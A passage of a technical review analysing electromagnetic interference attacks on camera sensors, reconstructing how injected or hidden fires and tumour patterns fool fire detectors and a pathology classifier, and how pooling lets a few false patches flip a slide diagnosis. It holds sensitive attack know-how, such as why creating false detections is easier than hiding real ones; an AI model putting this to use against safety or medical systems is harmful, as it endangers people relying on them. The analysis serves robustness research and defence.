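3. As a check, (63 + 94) / 200 is 78.5% and F1 comes to 74.6%. The published figures are 79% and 75%.

Under attack, recall was 8%, which gives 8 true positives and 92 misses. Accuracy was 15%, or 30 correct answers out of 200. Eight of those were fires, so 22 were true negatives and the other 78 fire-free pictures set off the alarm, give or take about one picture because of rounding. Precision gives a less exact count of false alarms here, because a published 9% could be anything from 8.5% to 9.5%, which allows between 76 and 86.

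The same steps work for the other three tests, and the counts reproduce every published fire score after rounding.

| Test | Condition | TP | FN | FP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA 2018, YOLOv5 | clean | 63 | 37 | 6 | 94 |
| | attacked | 8 | 92 | 78 | 22 |
| NASA 2018, FireNet | clean | 58 | 42 | 4 | 96 |
| | attacked | 9 | 91 | 73 | 27 |
| D-Fire, YOLOv5 | clean | 68 | 32 | 3 | 97 |
| | attacked | 11 | 89 | 69 | 31 |
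| D-Fire, FireNet | clean | 65 | 35 | 5 | 95 |
| | attacked | 4 | 96 | 70 | 30 |

Each group has 100 pictures, so the FN column gives the miss rate in percent and the FP column gives the false alarm rate. For YOLOv5 on the NASA pictures, the miss rate rose from 37% to 92% and the false alarm rate from 6% to 78%. Both rates also rose in the other tests. An attacked detector missed about nine fires in ten and reported a fire in roughly seven out of ten scenes that had none.

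The changes are large enough to be clear even with samples of 100. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the clean miss rate of 37% between 28% and 47%, and the attacked rate of 92% between 85% and 96%. The intervals for the false alarm rate are also far apart, at 3% to 12% clean and 69% to 85% under attack. The samples are too small for finer comparisons, such as whether YOLOv5 resists injection better than FireNet, since the two differ by only a few pictures in most columns.

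Even in the clean condition, the detectors missed between 32% and 42% of the fires. Sandireddy's YOLOv8n, at a threshold of 0.5, missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke. Part of the gap may be because the detectors are older models, and part may be because the NASA fire folder includes smoke pictures, some of which a detector that looks for flames will miss.

The non-fire pictures in D-Fire have a similar ambiguity. GAIA's *D-Fire* page, which the dataset's creators maintain, lists 15,705 pictures without flames, and 5,867 of those show smoke. If the researchers drew their 100 non-fire pictures from the whole group, about 37 would contain smoke, and a detector that correctly reported it would be marked wrong. The clean false alarm rates on D-Fire were only 3% and 5%, so either the sample contained little smoke or only fire boxes counted as alarms.

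The rebuilt counts, unlike the published scores, show how often the detectors reported injected fires compared with real ones. On the NASA images, YOLOv5 reported a fire in 78 of the scenes with an injected flame and 63 of the clean pictures of real fires, while FireNet reported 73 and 58. The gap was smaller on D-Fire, at 69 against 68 for YOLOv5 and 70 against 65 for FireNet. The false alarms on clean images show that a few of the alarms in the attacked scenes would have sounded anyway. Even so, the detectors reported injected fires about as readily as real ones, and perhaps more so. An attacker can choose a large, clear flame, while a collection of real fires includes distant and half-hidden ones.

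The hiding attacks suggest that the detectors were not reacting to interference in general. Those attacks left stripes on pictures of real fires, and the detectors raised the alarm on only 4% to 11% of these pictures. The researchers did not run the most direct check, which would have been to put stripes on pictures without fire.

### Why an accuracy below one half means reversed answers

An accuracy of 15% is much worse than guessing. A detector that guessed would score about 50% however often it raised the alarm, because half the pictures show a fire. If the interference had made the detector raise the alarm on 30% of pictures regardless of what they contained, it would have caught 30 of the 100 fires and stayed silent on 70 of the 100 other scenes, giving 100 right answers out of 200. If it had raised the alarm on 80% of pictures, it would have caught 80 fires and stayed silent on 20 other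 scenes, again giving 100 right answers.

On a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the relation is

accuracy = (1 + recall − false alarm rate) / 2

For YOLOv5 on the NASA pictures, this gives (1 + 0.63 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.785 in the clean condition and (1 + 0.08 − 0.78) / 2 = 0.15 under attack. Accuracy falls below one half only when the false alarm rate is higher than recall, meaning the detector is more likely to raise the alarm without a fire than with one. Under attack, its answers still depend on the scene, but in the wrong direction. Chance doesn't explain this result, because random guessing on 200 pictures would give 100 right answers on average, and the detector's 30 is about ten standard deviations below that.

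Flach (2007) notes in *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis* that inverting the predictions of a worse-than-random classifier makes it better than random. With every "fire" and "no fire" prediction swapped, the attacked YOLOv5 would have scored 85%, compared with 78.5% on clean images.

Inverting the detector's answers would not work as a defence, because an inverted detector would be wrong most of the time on unspoofed pictures. The attacked detector was usually wrong because the researchers knew the truth about each picture and chose the attack to contradict it, hiding a fire where there was one and creating one where there was none. They got the verdict they wanted on 170 of the 200 pictures, so the 15% accuracy is the share of pictures on which the attack failed.

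The attack did not cause all of those 170 errors, since the detector had already given 43 wrong answers on the clean pictures. Misses rose by 55 and false alarms by 72, so the attack reversed at least 127 of the 157 answers that had been right, or 81%. This percentage measures the attack's effect better than either score alone because it excludes the mistakes the detector made on the clean pictures.

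### What happened to the pathology classifier

For the pathology test, the researchers used DSMIL, a multiple-instance learning model for whole slides, and Camelyon16, a public collection of digitised lymph-node sections from breast cancer patients. They picked one slide at random, cut it into patches to fit the model's input size, and selected 100 with tumour and 100 without. For the creating attack, they extracted the features the model had recognised as cancer in the tumour patches and injected them into the normal ones. For the hiding attack, they covered the tumour features with stripes.

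In the paper's examples, the creating attack raised a normal patch's tumour score from 0.15 to 0.57, only a little past the halfway mark. The hiding attack lowered a tumour patch's score from 0.92 to 0.07, close to zero.

| Condition | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68% | 59% | 66% | 63% |
| Attacked | 37% | 33% | 40% | 34% |

The clean row's counts can be reconstructed as 59 tumour patches found, 41 missed, 28 false alarms and 72 correct negatives, which give an accuracy of 65.5% and an F1 of 63.1%.

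No whole numbers of patches fit all four figures published for the attacked row. The recall implies that the classifier found 33 tumour patches and missed 67. At a precision of 37%, it would have reported about 89 patches as tumour, 56 of them wrongly, which leaves 44 correct negatives. That makes 77 right answers out of 200, an accuracy of 38.5% instead of the published 40%, and an F1 of 35% instead of 34%. Starting from the published accuracy gives 80 right answers, so 47 correct negatives and 53 false alarms, but then precision would be 38%, not 37%.

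Ren and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. They may have averaged several runs or made a small error in one figure. The mismatch matters little, because on any reading the false alarm rate rose from 28% to between 52% and 57%, and the miss rate rose from 41% to 67%.

The attack did less damage to the pathology classifier than to the fire detectors, partly because the classifier was less accurate to begin with. It was right on 66% of clean patches, when guessing would have given 50%. The attack lowered its accuracy to about 40%. Random guessing would do that badly about 3 times in 1,000. The attack produced the answer the researchers wanted on roughly 60% of the patches, compared with 79% to 85% of the fire pictures.

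This baseline is far weaker than DSMIL's result in the paper that introduced it. *Dual-stream Multiple Instance Learning Network for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2020) reports an accuracy of about 90% on Camelyon16, but for whole slides. The model was trained on slide labels alone, without the collection's detailed tumour outlines, so judging it patch by patch sets it a harder task than the one it was built for. The experiment therefore measures how injection affects the model's classification of single patches, whereas a hospital would want to know how it affects the diagnosis of a slide.

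The most serious weakness of this test is probably that all 200 patches came from one slide, so they share the same tissue, staining and scan. If the model happens to do badly on that slide, the clean scores are too low for the collection as a whole. The injected tumour features also came from that slide, so their colour and texture suited the background better than features from another patient might have. The calculation of 3 in 1,000 treats the patches as independent, but patches from one slide are not. Two patches from each of 100 slides would have been more informative with the same number of pictures.

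### Night scenes and microscopes

In a separate trial, the researchers injected cars and people into 60 low-light backgrounds and ran three general-purpose detectors on the results: YOLOv4, YOLOv7 and Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object. An object counted as detected if the detector's confidence was above 0.5.

| Detector | Injected cars detected | Injected people detected |
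|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 98.3% | 100% |
| YOLOv7 | 96.67% | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN | 100% | 100% |

With 60 backgrounds, the two lower figures correspond to one and two missed cars. In their conference slides, Ren and colleagues gave a looser figure, a success rate of over 90% across 60 images. Even 60 successes out of 60 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 94%.

These rates are much higher than the 69% to 78% for injected fires, and darkness is one likely reason. In a separate measurement, Ren and colleagues could brighten a black background by up to 127 steps but could only darken a nearly white one, so a bright car on a black street is an easy case. The trial had no hiding attacks and no clean scores, so it shows only how reliably the detectors recognised a false object, not how often they would have missed real cars and people.

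QR codes gave a stricter check of how faithfully the interference reproduces a shape, because a scanner either decodes one or fails. The researchers injected several codes, and more than ten scanning systems all decoded them correctly.

The microscope trial came closest to real use because the sample was kidney tissue under the lens, while the patches in the DSMIL test reached the camera as pictures on a monitor. One microscope magnified up to 135 times, enough to study the structure of tissue, and the other up to 1,600 times, enough to see single cells. Both had CCD cameras from the manufacturer in place of an eyepiece. The researchers injected the cancer pattern from the DSMIL test into the live picture on both.

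This shows, as they claim, that the attack works on real instruments. They did not run a classifier on the microscope pictures or ask a pathologist to read them, so there are no scores to compare with the others. A specialist might also have found the pictures odd, because the pattern came from a lymph node and the tissue from a kidney.

### Whether the clean pictures also went through the camera

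Ren and colleagues displayed the attacked pictures on a monitor, photographed them through a lens with a low-resolution camera, and fed the results to the model. They do not state whether the clean pictures went through the same process or came straight from the dataset. If the clean pictures came straight from the dataset, photographing the monitor, rather than the interference, may have caused some of the drop in scores.

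Photographing an image can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, even without an attack. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 1,000 test images of everyday objects and animals on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the camera's automatic exposure. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 86.3% on the original files to 32.2% on the photographs. A much larger model, DINOv2-g, fell less, from 94.7% to 84.3%. With the best manual camera settings, ResNet-50 reached 80.1%, so much of its loss came from the camera settings.

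Small choices in how images are printed and photographed can also change accuracy. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 images on paper, photographed them in four ways, and averaged the accuracy of 12 model configurations. Accuracy was 54% on small prints and 61% with zoom, compared with 86% on larger prints and 88% with zoom. The same models reached only 28% on photographs of the same 20 images that another team had released earlier. Yuan and colleagues could not isolate the cause of this last gap, and they ask researchers to report exactly how they capture their images.

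Those studies concern classifiers with hundreds of possible answers, so their figures do not carry over to fire detection. However, there is still a limit to how much harm photographing can do. At worst, a poor photograph leaves a detector with no information about the scene, which gives a score of 50% on a balanced test. A lower score needs a cause that pushes the answers the wrong way, and poor focus or dull colours are unlikely to make forests look like flames and flames look like forests.

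For YOLOv5 on the NASA pictures, photographing could account for at most the fall from 79% to 50%, so the interference must have caused the further fall to 15%. The rise in false alarms from 6 to 78 can also be attributed to the interference, since a worse picture of a lake should not contain a fire.

The hiding result is less certain. Misses rose from 37 to 92, but even without stripes, a blurred or badly exposed photograph of a monitor could well have caused some of the 55 extra misses. The pathology result is the least certain, because the accuracy under attack was 40%, only 10 points below the 50% that a useless picture would give.

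Some evidence suggests that the comparison was fair. In a separate study of whether human viewers notice the injected patterns, the researchers photographed both the real and the falsified pictures from the monitor, and said they did so for fairness. They evidently knew of the problem, and may have done the same when testing the detectors. The modest recall on clean pictures is also consistent with the camera having already reduced their quality, although older models and difficult pictures explain it just as well. Scores for the original files, the photographs without interference and the photographs with it would have shown whether the comparison was fair.

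### How far the results reach beyond the bench

The fire and pathology scores apply to a CCD camera, which only a minority of fire systems use, with the source of the interference 7 cm away. Ren and colleagues found that the injected pattern grew fainter as they moved the source away, over a range of 60 cm. In a separate demonstration with different equipment, they reached 1 m, twice the distance Köhler's team had reached, but they did not score a detector at that range. A fire camera is harder to approach than a microscope on a laboratory bench. It usually hangs from a ceiling or a mast, so an attacker would have to climb up to it or leave a device beside it. The researchers consider leaving a device realistic, and imagine a disguised one next to an unattended camera.

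The tests used still pictures, whereas a fire camera supplies video. A system could sound the alarm only when several frames in a row agree, so a pattern that flickered or drifted would not trigger it. Ren and colleagues report that they could hold an injected image in place over consecutive frames and even animate it. This weakens that defence, though they did not measure how long the image stayed steady or how a detector responded to it.

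The choice of pictures also limits how far the result applies. The NASA collection's fire-free pictures are mostly landscapes, which look little like the inside of a warehouse. D-Fire is more varied. *Integrating Color and Contour Analysis with Deep Learning* estimates that 40% of it comes from the internet and 30% from surveillance cameras, with staged fires making up most of the rest. Half the pictures in this test had a fire in them, whereas real alarm cameras see one very rarely. Miss rates and false alarm rates do not depend on that mix, but precision, accuracy and F1 do, so those three scores would be different in a building even if the detector behaved the same way.

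## How YOLO-family detectors fail under sensor interference

Ren and colleagues tested fire detectors with a CCD camera. In CMOS cameras, interference leaves only stripes, coloured bands and noise, which make detectors fail by shifting the confidence scores of their bounding boxes.

### From disturbed pixels to a lost box

The damage builds up in four steps.

1. Interference changes pixel values. A coloured band can weaken the edge of an object, shift its colour, or add an edge where there was none.
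2. This changes the output of the network's first layers. Later layers build on that output and pass the disturbance on.
3. The head calculates a confidence for each possible box from the altered features. Boxes around a real object may score lower, and boxes around part of the pattern may score higher.
4. Software discards every box below the confidence threshold, which stays the same however poor the picture is.

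Interference can lower a real object's score below the confidence threshold, which removes its box, or raise the score of a patch of interference above the threshold, which creates a false box. It can also change an object's class. If "truck" scores higher than "car" for a real car, the result counts as both a false truck and a missed car. A box that moves too far from its object also counts as both a false positive and a miss.

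A small drop in confidence can remove a detection. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a large flame a score of 0.90 and a distant one 0.53, and interference lowers both by 7%. The large flame now scores 0.84 and still sets off the alarm. The distant flame scores 0.49, so the detector leaves it out of the output.

In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) used sound to vibrate a webcam while it filmed 100 photographs on a monitor, then ran YOLO11 on the video. At the worst settings, average confidence fell by just over 7%, and the rate of detections scoring at least 0.5 fell by nearly 10%. The detector no longer found bowls and a cup, and it labelled a piece of road as a person. The webcam was fixed directly to the loudspeaker, so the test doesn't show how easily someone could cause this vibration from across a room.

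Many real fires score close enough to the threshold for this to matter. In Sandireddy's tests, YOLOv8n's highest-scoring box was between 0.25 and 0.5 on 13% of the images with fire or smoke.

### Street scenes under rainbow bands

The rainbow-band study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on six detectors. They displayed 93 street scenes on a screen and recorded them through a CMOS sensor, with and without interference. Their labels covered people, cars, motorcycles, buses, trucks and traffic lights. Both conditions used the screen and the camera, so photographing a screen cannot explain the difference between them.

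Four of the six detectors were small YOLO models. The other two were Faster R-CNN and DETR, which is a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part. Each cell gives the clean score, then the score under interference.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5nu | 75.3% → 62.8% | 71.9% → 51.3% | 77.5% → 63.2% |
| YOLOv8n | 73.6% → 81.0% | 75.0% → 55.5% | 79.7% → 68.4% |
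| YOLOv10n | 74.5% → 66.7% | 77.4% → 60.7% | 82.0% → 67.2% |
| YOLO11n | 78.4% → 67.8% | 70.9% → 55.0% | 77.4% → 64.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.1% → 49.2% | 74.2% → 73.5% | 83.2% → 79.3% |
| DETR | 30.7% → 28.4% | 74.5% → 70.2% | 72.4% → 65.7% |

All four YOLO models lost between 16 and 21 points of recall. Precision also fell for three of them, but it rose by more than 7 points for YOLOv8n.

### How YOLOv8n became more precise while missing more

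Precision covers only the boxes a detector draws, so it can rise when the detector draws fewer boxes. Assuming each published score pools all the objects, the percentages can be converted to approximate counts per 1,000 labelled objects.

| Detector | Objects found | False boxes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5nu | 719 → 513 | 236 → 304 |
| YOLOv8n | 750 → 555 | 269 → 130 |

Under interference, YOLOv8n lost about a quarter of its correct boxes and about half of its false ones. False boxes tend to have lower scores, so a general drop in confidence removes a larger share of them, much as raising the threshold would. YOLOv5nu lost even more of its correct boxes and produced more false ones, so both its precision and its recall fell. A user who looked only at precision would conclude that interference had improved YOLOv8n, but the share of objects it missed rose from 25% to 44.5%.

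Only one of the six detectors became more precise under the interference. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, suggest that this happened because the interference wasn't tuned against a particular model. That may be part of the reason, but the other five detectors received the same untuned interference.

The scoring method could also have contributed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not state their confidence thresholds, and common YOLO evaluation software picks the threshold that gives the best F1 on each test. If they used that setting, YOLOv8n's threshold may have been higher for the disturbed images. Its mAP, which doesn't depend on any single threshold, still fell by 11 points, so the interference hurt detection regardless of how the threshold was set.

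Natural faults can have a similar effect. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, trained a YOLOv11 model to find pedestrians and tested it with a fixed threshold of 0.7. On poor-quality images, the model missed more pedestrians, though the boxes it drew were still usually right. They call missed objects "silent" errors because a second sensor has nothing to check when the detector reports no object. They recover some of the missed pedestrians by automatically lowering the threshold when image quality drops. In a fire camera, the same method would help against stripes that hide a flame but would make a faint injected flame more likely to set off the alarm.

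### Why Faster R-CNN hardly moved, and when it does

Faster R-CNN lost less than one point each of precision and recall under the rainbow bands. Its mAP@0.5:0.95, which depends more on accurate box placement, fell further, from 60.8% to 54.4%. The detector still found nearly as many objects, but its boxes probably fitted them less well.

Faster R-CNN's two-stage design may not explain its better result, because the models also differed in other ways. The Faster R-CNN model was far larger than the YOLO models, which were all the smallest of their versions. Its precision of 50% on clean images also suggests a low confidence threshold. With a low threshold, many objects score well above the cut-off, so they can lose some confidence and still be detected.

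Faster R-CNN did much worse in an earlier test with a different kind of interference. In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) photographed a real street from a bridge, taking two pictures in quick succession, one with interference and one without. They collected 94 such pairs and added 85 from an older set photographed from a monitor. The interference dropped rows of pixels, leaving coloured stripes across the pictures.

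Three detectors were first adapted to the clean pictures in each of two sets. Under interference, Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 67.6% to 50.5% on one set and from 69.9% to 42.8% on the other. YOLOv8's mAP fell further, from 68.0% to 31.1% and from 81.9% to 37.3%. Co-DETR, a transformer, lost less than 2 points on either set.

The three detectors also failed in different ways. The stripes stopped Faster R-CNN's first stage from proposing regions around some objects, especially small ones such as distant people, and the second stage cannot recover objects the first stage missed. On the street photographs, YOLOv8 missed 92 objects and reported 38 that did not exist, 34 of them trucks. A map of the image areas that most influenced its output suggested that it had mistaken broad bands of interference for parts of a truck.

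On the older set, the same YOLOv8 model detected only one false object but missed 94 real ones. Its precision was 99.8% and its recall was 44.1%. Both figures somewhat overstate its performance, because the researchers excluded errors they did not attribute to the interference.

### Simulated stripes and retraining

Collecting disturbed images is slow, so in 2024 Zhang, Cheung and colleagues reproduced the stripes in software (*Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*). A CMOS sensor sends its image row by row, and the cameras they studied discard a damaged row and move the next one up. Because rows of green and red pixels alternate with rows of blue and green ones, the processor assigns the wrong colours to every row after the gap until another lost row restores the order. The affected rows form a purple stripe. The software deletes rows from a raw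 image, closes the gaps and applies the usual colour processing.

To check the method, the researchers photographed 100 pictures on a monitor under real interference, then simulated it by deleting the same rows in software. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the simulated images scored about 0.9 against the real ones, as high as two clean photos of the same picture. Detectors also lost similar amounts of mAP on both kinds of image. Statistical tests showed no significant difference, though that does not prove there is none.

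They then retrained three detectors on 700 photographs and tested them on 300 others, all from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The table gives mAP@0.5:0.95.

| Detector | Clean images, before retraining | Striped images, before retraining | Striped images, after retraining on clean images | Striped images, after retraining on striped images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 46% | 37% | 33% | 40% |
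| DETR | 35% | 16% | 13% | 22% |
| Faster R-CNN | 36% | 18% | 20% | 22% |

Retraining on striped images modestly improved all three detectors, while further training on clean images helped only Faster R-CNN, and only slightly. The paper's headline claim is that retraining can recover "up to 91%" of performance. That figure comes from YOLOX at an IoU of 0.75, which scored 47% on clean images and 37% on striped ones before retraining. Retraining raised its score on striped images to 43%, which is 91% of the clean score but regains only 6 of the 10 points lost to the stripes. The researchers do not give the retrained models' scores on clean images, so we can't tell from the table whether retraining reduced accuracy on them.

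The stripes may not have caused all of the loss. The researchers had to convert the public photographs from finished images back to an unprocessed form before deleting rows, and they estimated that this conversion alone typically lowers performance by 5% to 20%. A later version of the paper, *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, adds that both training and testing used simulated stripes, so it is unclear whether the benefit of that training carries over to pictures from a camera under real interference. The later version also describes a different defence, *Anti-ESIA* (2026), by some of the same researchers. It deliberately discards part of the image and keeps at least about 80% of a model's original performance, but in a fire camera the discarded part could contain the only visible flame.

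### Noise and clouds in wildfire smoke detection

Ide and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models*, come closer to fire detection, although they altered stored images instead of disturbing a camera. They trained YOLOv8n, a convolutional network, and RT-DETR-l, a transformer with about ten times as many weights, on 2,704 images. They tested both on 1,661 images from fixed wildfire cameras, all showing smoke. On the unaltered images, mAP@0.5:0.95 was 39.0% for YOLOv8n and 32.2% for RT-DETR-l.

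In the first test, they mixed random noise into the whole image:

x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr

Here x is the original image, r is random noise, σ is the standard deviation of the image's pixel values, and a is the noise level. At a = 0.21, the image keeps 79% of its original brightness and gains some noise. Ide and Yang describe the change as barely visible, apart from a slight dimming.

At that level, YOLOv8n lost 51% of its mAP and RT-DETR-l lost 87%, leaving scores of roughly 19% and 4%. In one example, YOLOv8n's confidence in a smoke plume fell from 0.79 to 0.62. In another, RT-DETR-l's confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.38. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only the YOLOv8n detection would still count. YOLOv8n tended to report only thick white smoke, while RT-DETR-l tended to report plain sky as smoke, once with a confidence of 0.59.

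In the second test, Ide and Yang pasted a small picture of a cloud at each of 625 positions in every image. In about 9 in a million trials, the cloud made YOLOv8n miss smoke it had previously found, and this never happened with RT-DETR-l. In images where a model had originally missed the smoke, adding the cloud produced a detection in 49.5% of trials for YOLOv8n and 33.7% for RT-DETR-l. The paper's text describes these results the other way round, as detected smoke becoming missed smoke, but its definitions and table do not support that reading.

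The new detections are hard to interpret because a box anywhere in the image counted as a success. The boxes fell on the cloud itself at only 32 of about a million positions for YOLOv8n and at 98 for RT-DETR-l. All the test images contained smoke, so the test cannot show how often a cloud would cause a false alarm in a smoke-free landscape.

The transformer was the weaker model under noise here, whereas Co-DETR, also a transformer, was the strongest under stripes in the street study. Ide and Yang suggest that transformers need more training data than wildfire datasets provide. An architecture that withstands one disturbance may not withstand another, so a fire detector needs testing on the kinds of interference its own camera is likely to encounter.

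### Tests on newer detectors

Recent studies test newer versions of YOLO, but mostly against natural or simulated faults. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler, 2026) compared versions 5, 8, 9, 10 and 11 on altered images and found that strong noise and strong blur did the most harm. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that mAP fell steadily for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR as image corruption grew more severe. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) tests the still newer YOLO26, but on video frames altered to remove pedestrians, not on interference with a camera.

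Fewer studies examine actual fire cameras. *veriFIRE* (2026) covers an infrared wildfire detector carried on aircraft, whose network compares the current frame with one from before the fire and gives a single confidence score. The researchers used formal verification, which checks mathematically whether the network's answer can change within a defined range of disturbances, including sensor blur. None of these studies exposed a fire camera to electromagnetic interference.

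### What carries over to fire detection

The same basic mechanism affects fire detectors, because they use the same kinds of network and the same fixed thresholds as street detectors. Thin smoke and small, distant flames are most likely to be missed, since they often score only just above the threshold even without interference.

The size of the losses in the street studies does not carry over to fire detection. A car keeps its outline when a coloured band crosses it, but a flame has no fixed shape, and a detector probably relies more on colour to find it. Coloured interference could therefore harm fire detection more than street detection, or cause false alarms if a band were orange. The street studies did not test this because their images contained no labelled fires.

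They also counted individual objects, while a fire alarm needs only one sufficiently confident box. If a picture shows three flames and interference hides two, recall for that picture falls to 33% but the alarm still sounds. A 20-point loss of recall on street objects could therefore mean a much smaller loss of alarms, at least for large fires, but if the only thing to detect is a faint plume of smoke, losing its box means the alarm doesn't sound.

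An attacker who causes stripes or rainbow bands does not choose the picture the detector sees. Stripes can make a detector report objects that aren't there, as YOLOv8's false trucks show, but the type of object depended on the model and the scene. The CMOS studies give no reason to expect stripes to set off false fire alarms as reliably as Ren and colleagues' injected flames did. For a fire camera with a CMOS sensor, the evidence better supports the danger that the detector will miss a real fire.

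## How one false patch can change a slide diagnosis

A false detection in one patch out of thousands can change a slide diagnosis, just as a single false detection can set off a fire alarm. Whether the diagnosis changes depends on pooling, the step in which a multiple-instance model combines its patch results into one answer for the slide.

### From thousands of patches to one score

The model first converts each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding (h), that describes how the patch looks. Multiplying the embedding by a set of learned weights (W) gives the patch a score. Two simple kinds of pooling work directly on these scores:

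Mean pooling: c = (Wh₁ + Wh₂ + … + Wh_N) / N

Maximum pooling: c = max(Wh₁, Wh₂, …, Wh_N)

Slides in Camelyon16, the lymph-node collection that Ren and colleagues used, have about 8,000 patches on average. If a slide's score is the mean of its patch scores, one false patch in a slide of that size has a weight of 1/8,000. Under maximum pooling, that patch alone sets the slide's score if it scores higher than the rest.

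Attention pooling falls between the two. A small network calculates a relevance value (e) for each patch, a function called softmax turns these values into weights that add up to 1, and the model scores the weighted sum of the embeddings:

a_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_N))

b = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N

Softmax exaggerates differences between relevance scores. If one patch out of 8,000 scores 5 and all the others score 0, it gets 1.8% of the total weight, about 146 times its share in a plain average. If it scores 10, it gets 73%.

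DSMIL, the model in Ren and colleagues' pathology test, uses both a maximum and attention. *Dual-stream Multiple Instance Learning Network for Whole Slide Image Classification* describes the five-step calculation.

1. The first stream scores every patch and keeps the highest score, Wh_m. The patch with that score is the "critical instance", or critical patch.
2. The second stream calculates two new lists of numbers from each embedding: a query, q_i = W_q h_i, for comparing patches, and an information vector, v_i = W_v h_i, for describing their content.
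3. It weights each patch by how well its query matches the critical patch's query: U_i = exp(q_i · q_m) / Σ exp(q_k · q_m), where the sum runs over all patches k.
4. It adds up the information vectors with these weights, b = Σ U_i v_i, and scores the total as W_b b.
5. The slide's score is the average of the two streams: c = ½ (Wh_m + W_b b).

If a false patch gets the highest score, it supplies the first stream's score and becomes the standard against which the second stream compares every other patch.

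The second stream can still outweigh the first if it gives the false patch little weight. Suppose a score above zero means "tumour", the false patch scores +3 in either stream, and each of the other 7,999 patches scores −4. The first stream comes to +3. If the false patch gets 1.8% of the second stream's weight, that stream comes to about −3.9, the average of the two is about −0.4, and the model reports no tumour. If it gets 73%, the second stream comes to about +1.1, the average is about +2.1, and the model reports a tumour.

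Pooling that gives so much weight to a few patches has a practical benefit. DSMIL's developers compared four kinds of pooling on the same embeddings.

| Pooling | Accuracy on Camelyon16 (tumour or none) | Accuracy on lung cancer slides (which of two types) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79.8% | 88.6% |
| Maximum | 83.0% | 80.9% |
| Attention | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| DSMIL | 86.8% | 91.9% |

Tumour usually covers less than 10% of the tissue in a positive Camelyon16 slide, so averaging over all patches dilutes it. In the lung slides it covers more than 80%, and averaging does better than taking the maximum. The Camelyon16 test has only 129 slides, and the gap between the two methods there is four slides. Still, a model that has to find a small tumour must let a few patches outweigh thousands, which means a few false patches can outweigh thousands too.

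These formulas don't include a patch's position on the slide. Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, shuffled the positions of patches on breast cancer slides while leaving their embeddings alone. AUC barely changed for DSMIL or for TransMIL, a transformer with a built-in way of using position. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive slide above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. So a false tumour patch would probably count just as much in a place where no tumour could grow.

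### Why creating a tumour is easier than hiding one

Under maximum pooling, a slide is positive as soon as one patch scores above the threshold. If each normal patch has a chance p of doing so by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a healthy slide with N patches comes out positive is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a slide has 10,000 patches and one false positive is enough to change its diagnosis, a classifier that is right on 99.99% of normal patches would misdiagnose about 63% of healthy slides without any attack, assuming its errors are independent. To keep misdiagnosed healthy slides down to 5%, it could make only about one mistake in 195,000 normal patches.

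A hiding attack has to work on every tumour patch, because any patch left above the threshold keeps the slide positive. In Ren and colleagues' test, the classifier missed 67% of attacked tumour patches. If a slide has ten tumour patches and each has an independent 0.67 chance of being missed, the chance of missing all ten is 0.67¹⁰, or about 2%.

For comparison, the table gives a creating attack the same 0.67 chance of success on each patch.

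| Patches attacked | Creating attack changes the slide | Hiding attack changes the slide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 96% | 30% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 2% |

Extra patches help a creating attack, which needs only one success, and hinder a hiding attack, which cannot afford one failure.

The creating column overstates the attacker's chances, because a slide model needs a far stricter threshold than a patch test. Ren and colleagues' classifier raised false alarms on 28% of clean patches, and at that rate maximum pooling would report a tumour on practically every healthy slide. An injected pattern would have to score higher than every one of thousands of normal patches, and the one in their published example reached only 0.57. Injecting many patches can make up for some of this. If only 1 injected patch in 20 passed the strict threshold, 50 of them would still give a 92% chance that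 at least one did. The strict threshold also makes a hiding attack easier, because more tumour patches already fall below it.

Tumour size also matters. A large tumour may fill hundreds of patches, and if patches are missed independently, no plausible miss rate would hide them all. A metastasis that fills only three patches is much easier to miss entirely. In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo (2024) tested attention-based models by adding and removing pieces of tissue. They found that models trained to detect breast cancer metastases may already overlook small tumours, and that non-tumour tissue can mislead them.

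Attention pooling has no fixed rule that one positive patch is enough, but changing a diagnosis by hiding patches can be hard there as well. Li and Su (2026) found in *GCE-MIL* that removing the patches a model had selected as evidence barely changed its prediction, evidently because the rest of the slide supported the same answer. An attacker who covered only the areas marked on the model's attention map might therefore achieve little. But this result is an average over nine datasets and may not hold for slides where a few patches contain all the evidence.

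### When many patches fail together

The 2% and 63% figures both depend on the assumption that each patch is affected independently. This is doubtful for interference, which disturbs a whole picture at a time. Tumour patches often lie side by side, so a stripe that crosses one may also cross its neighbours.

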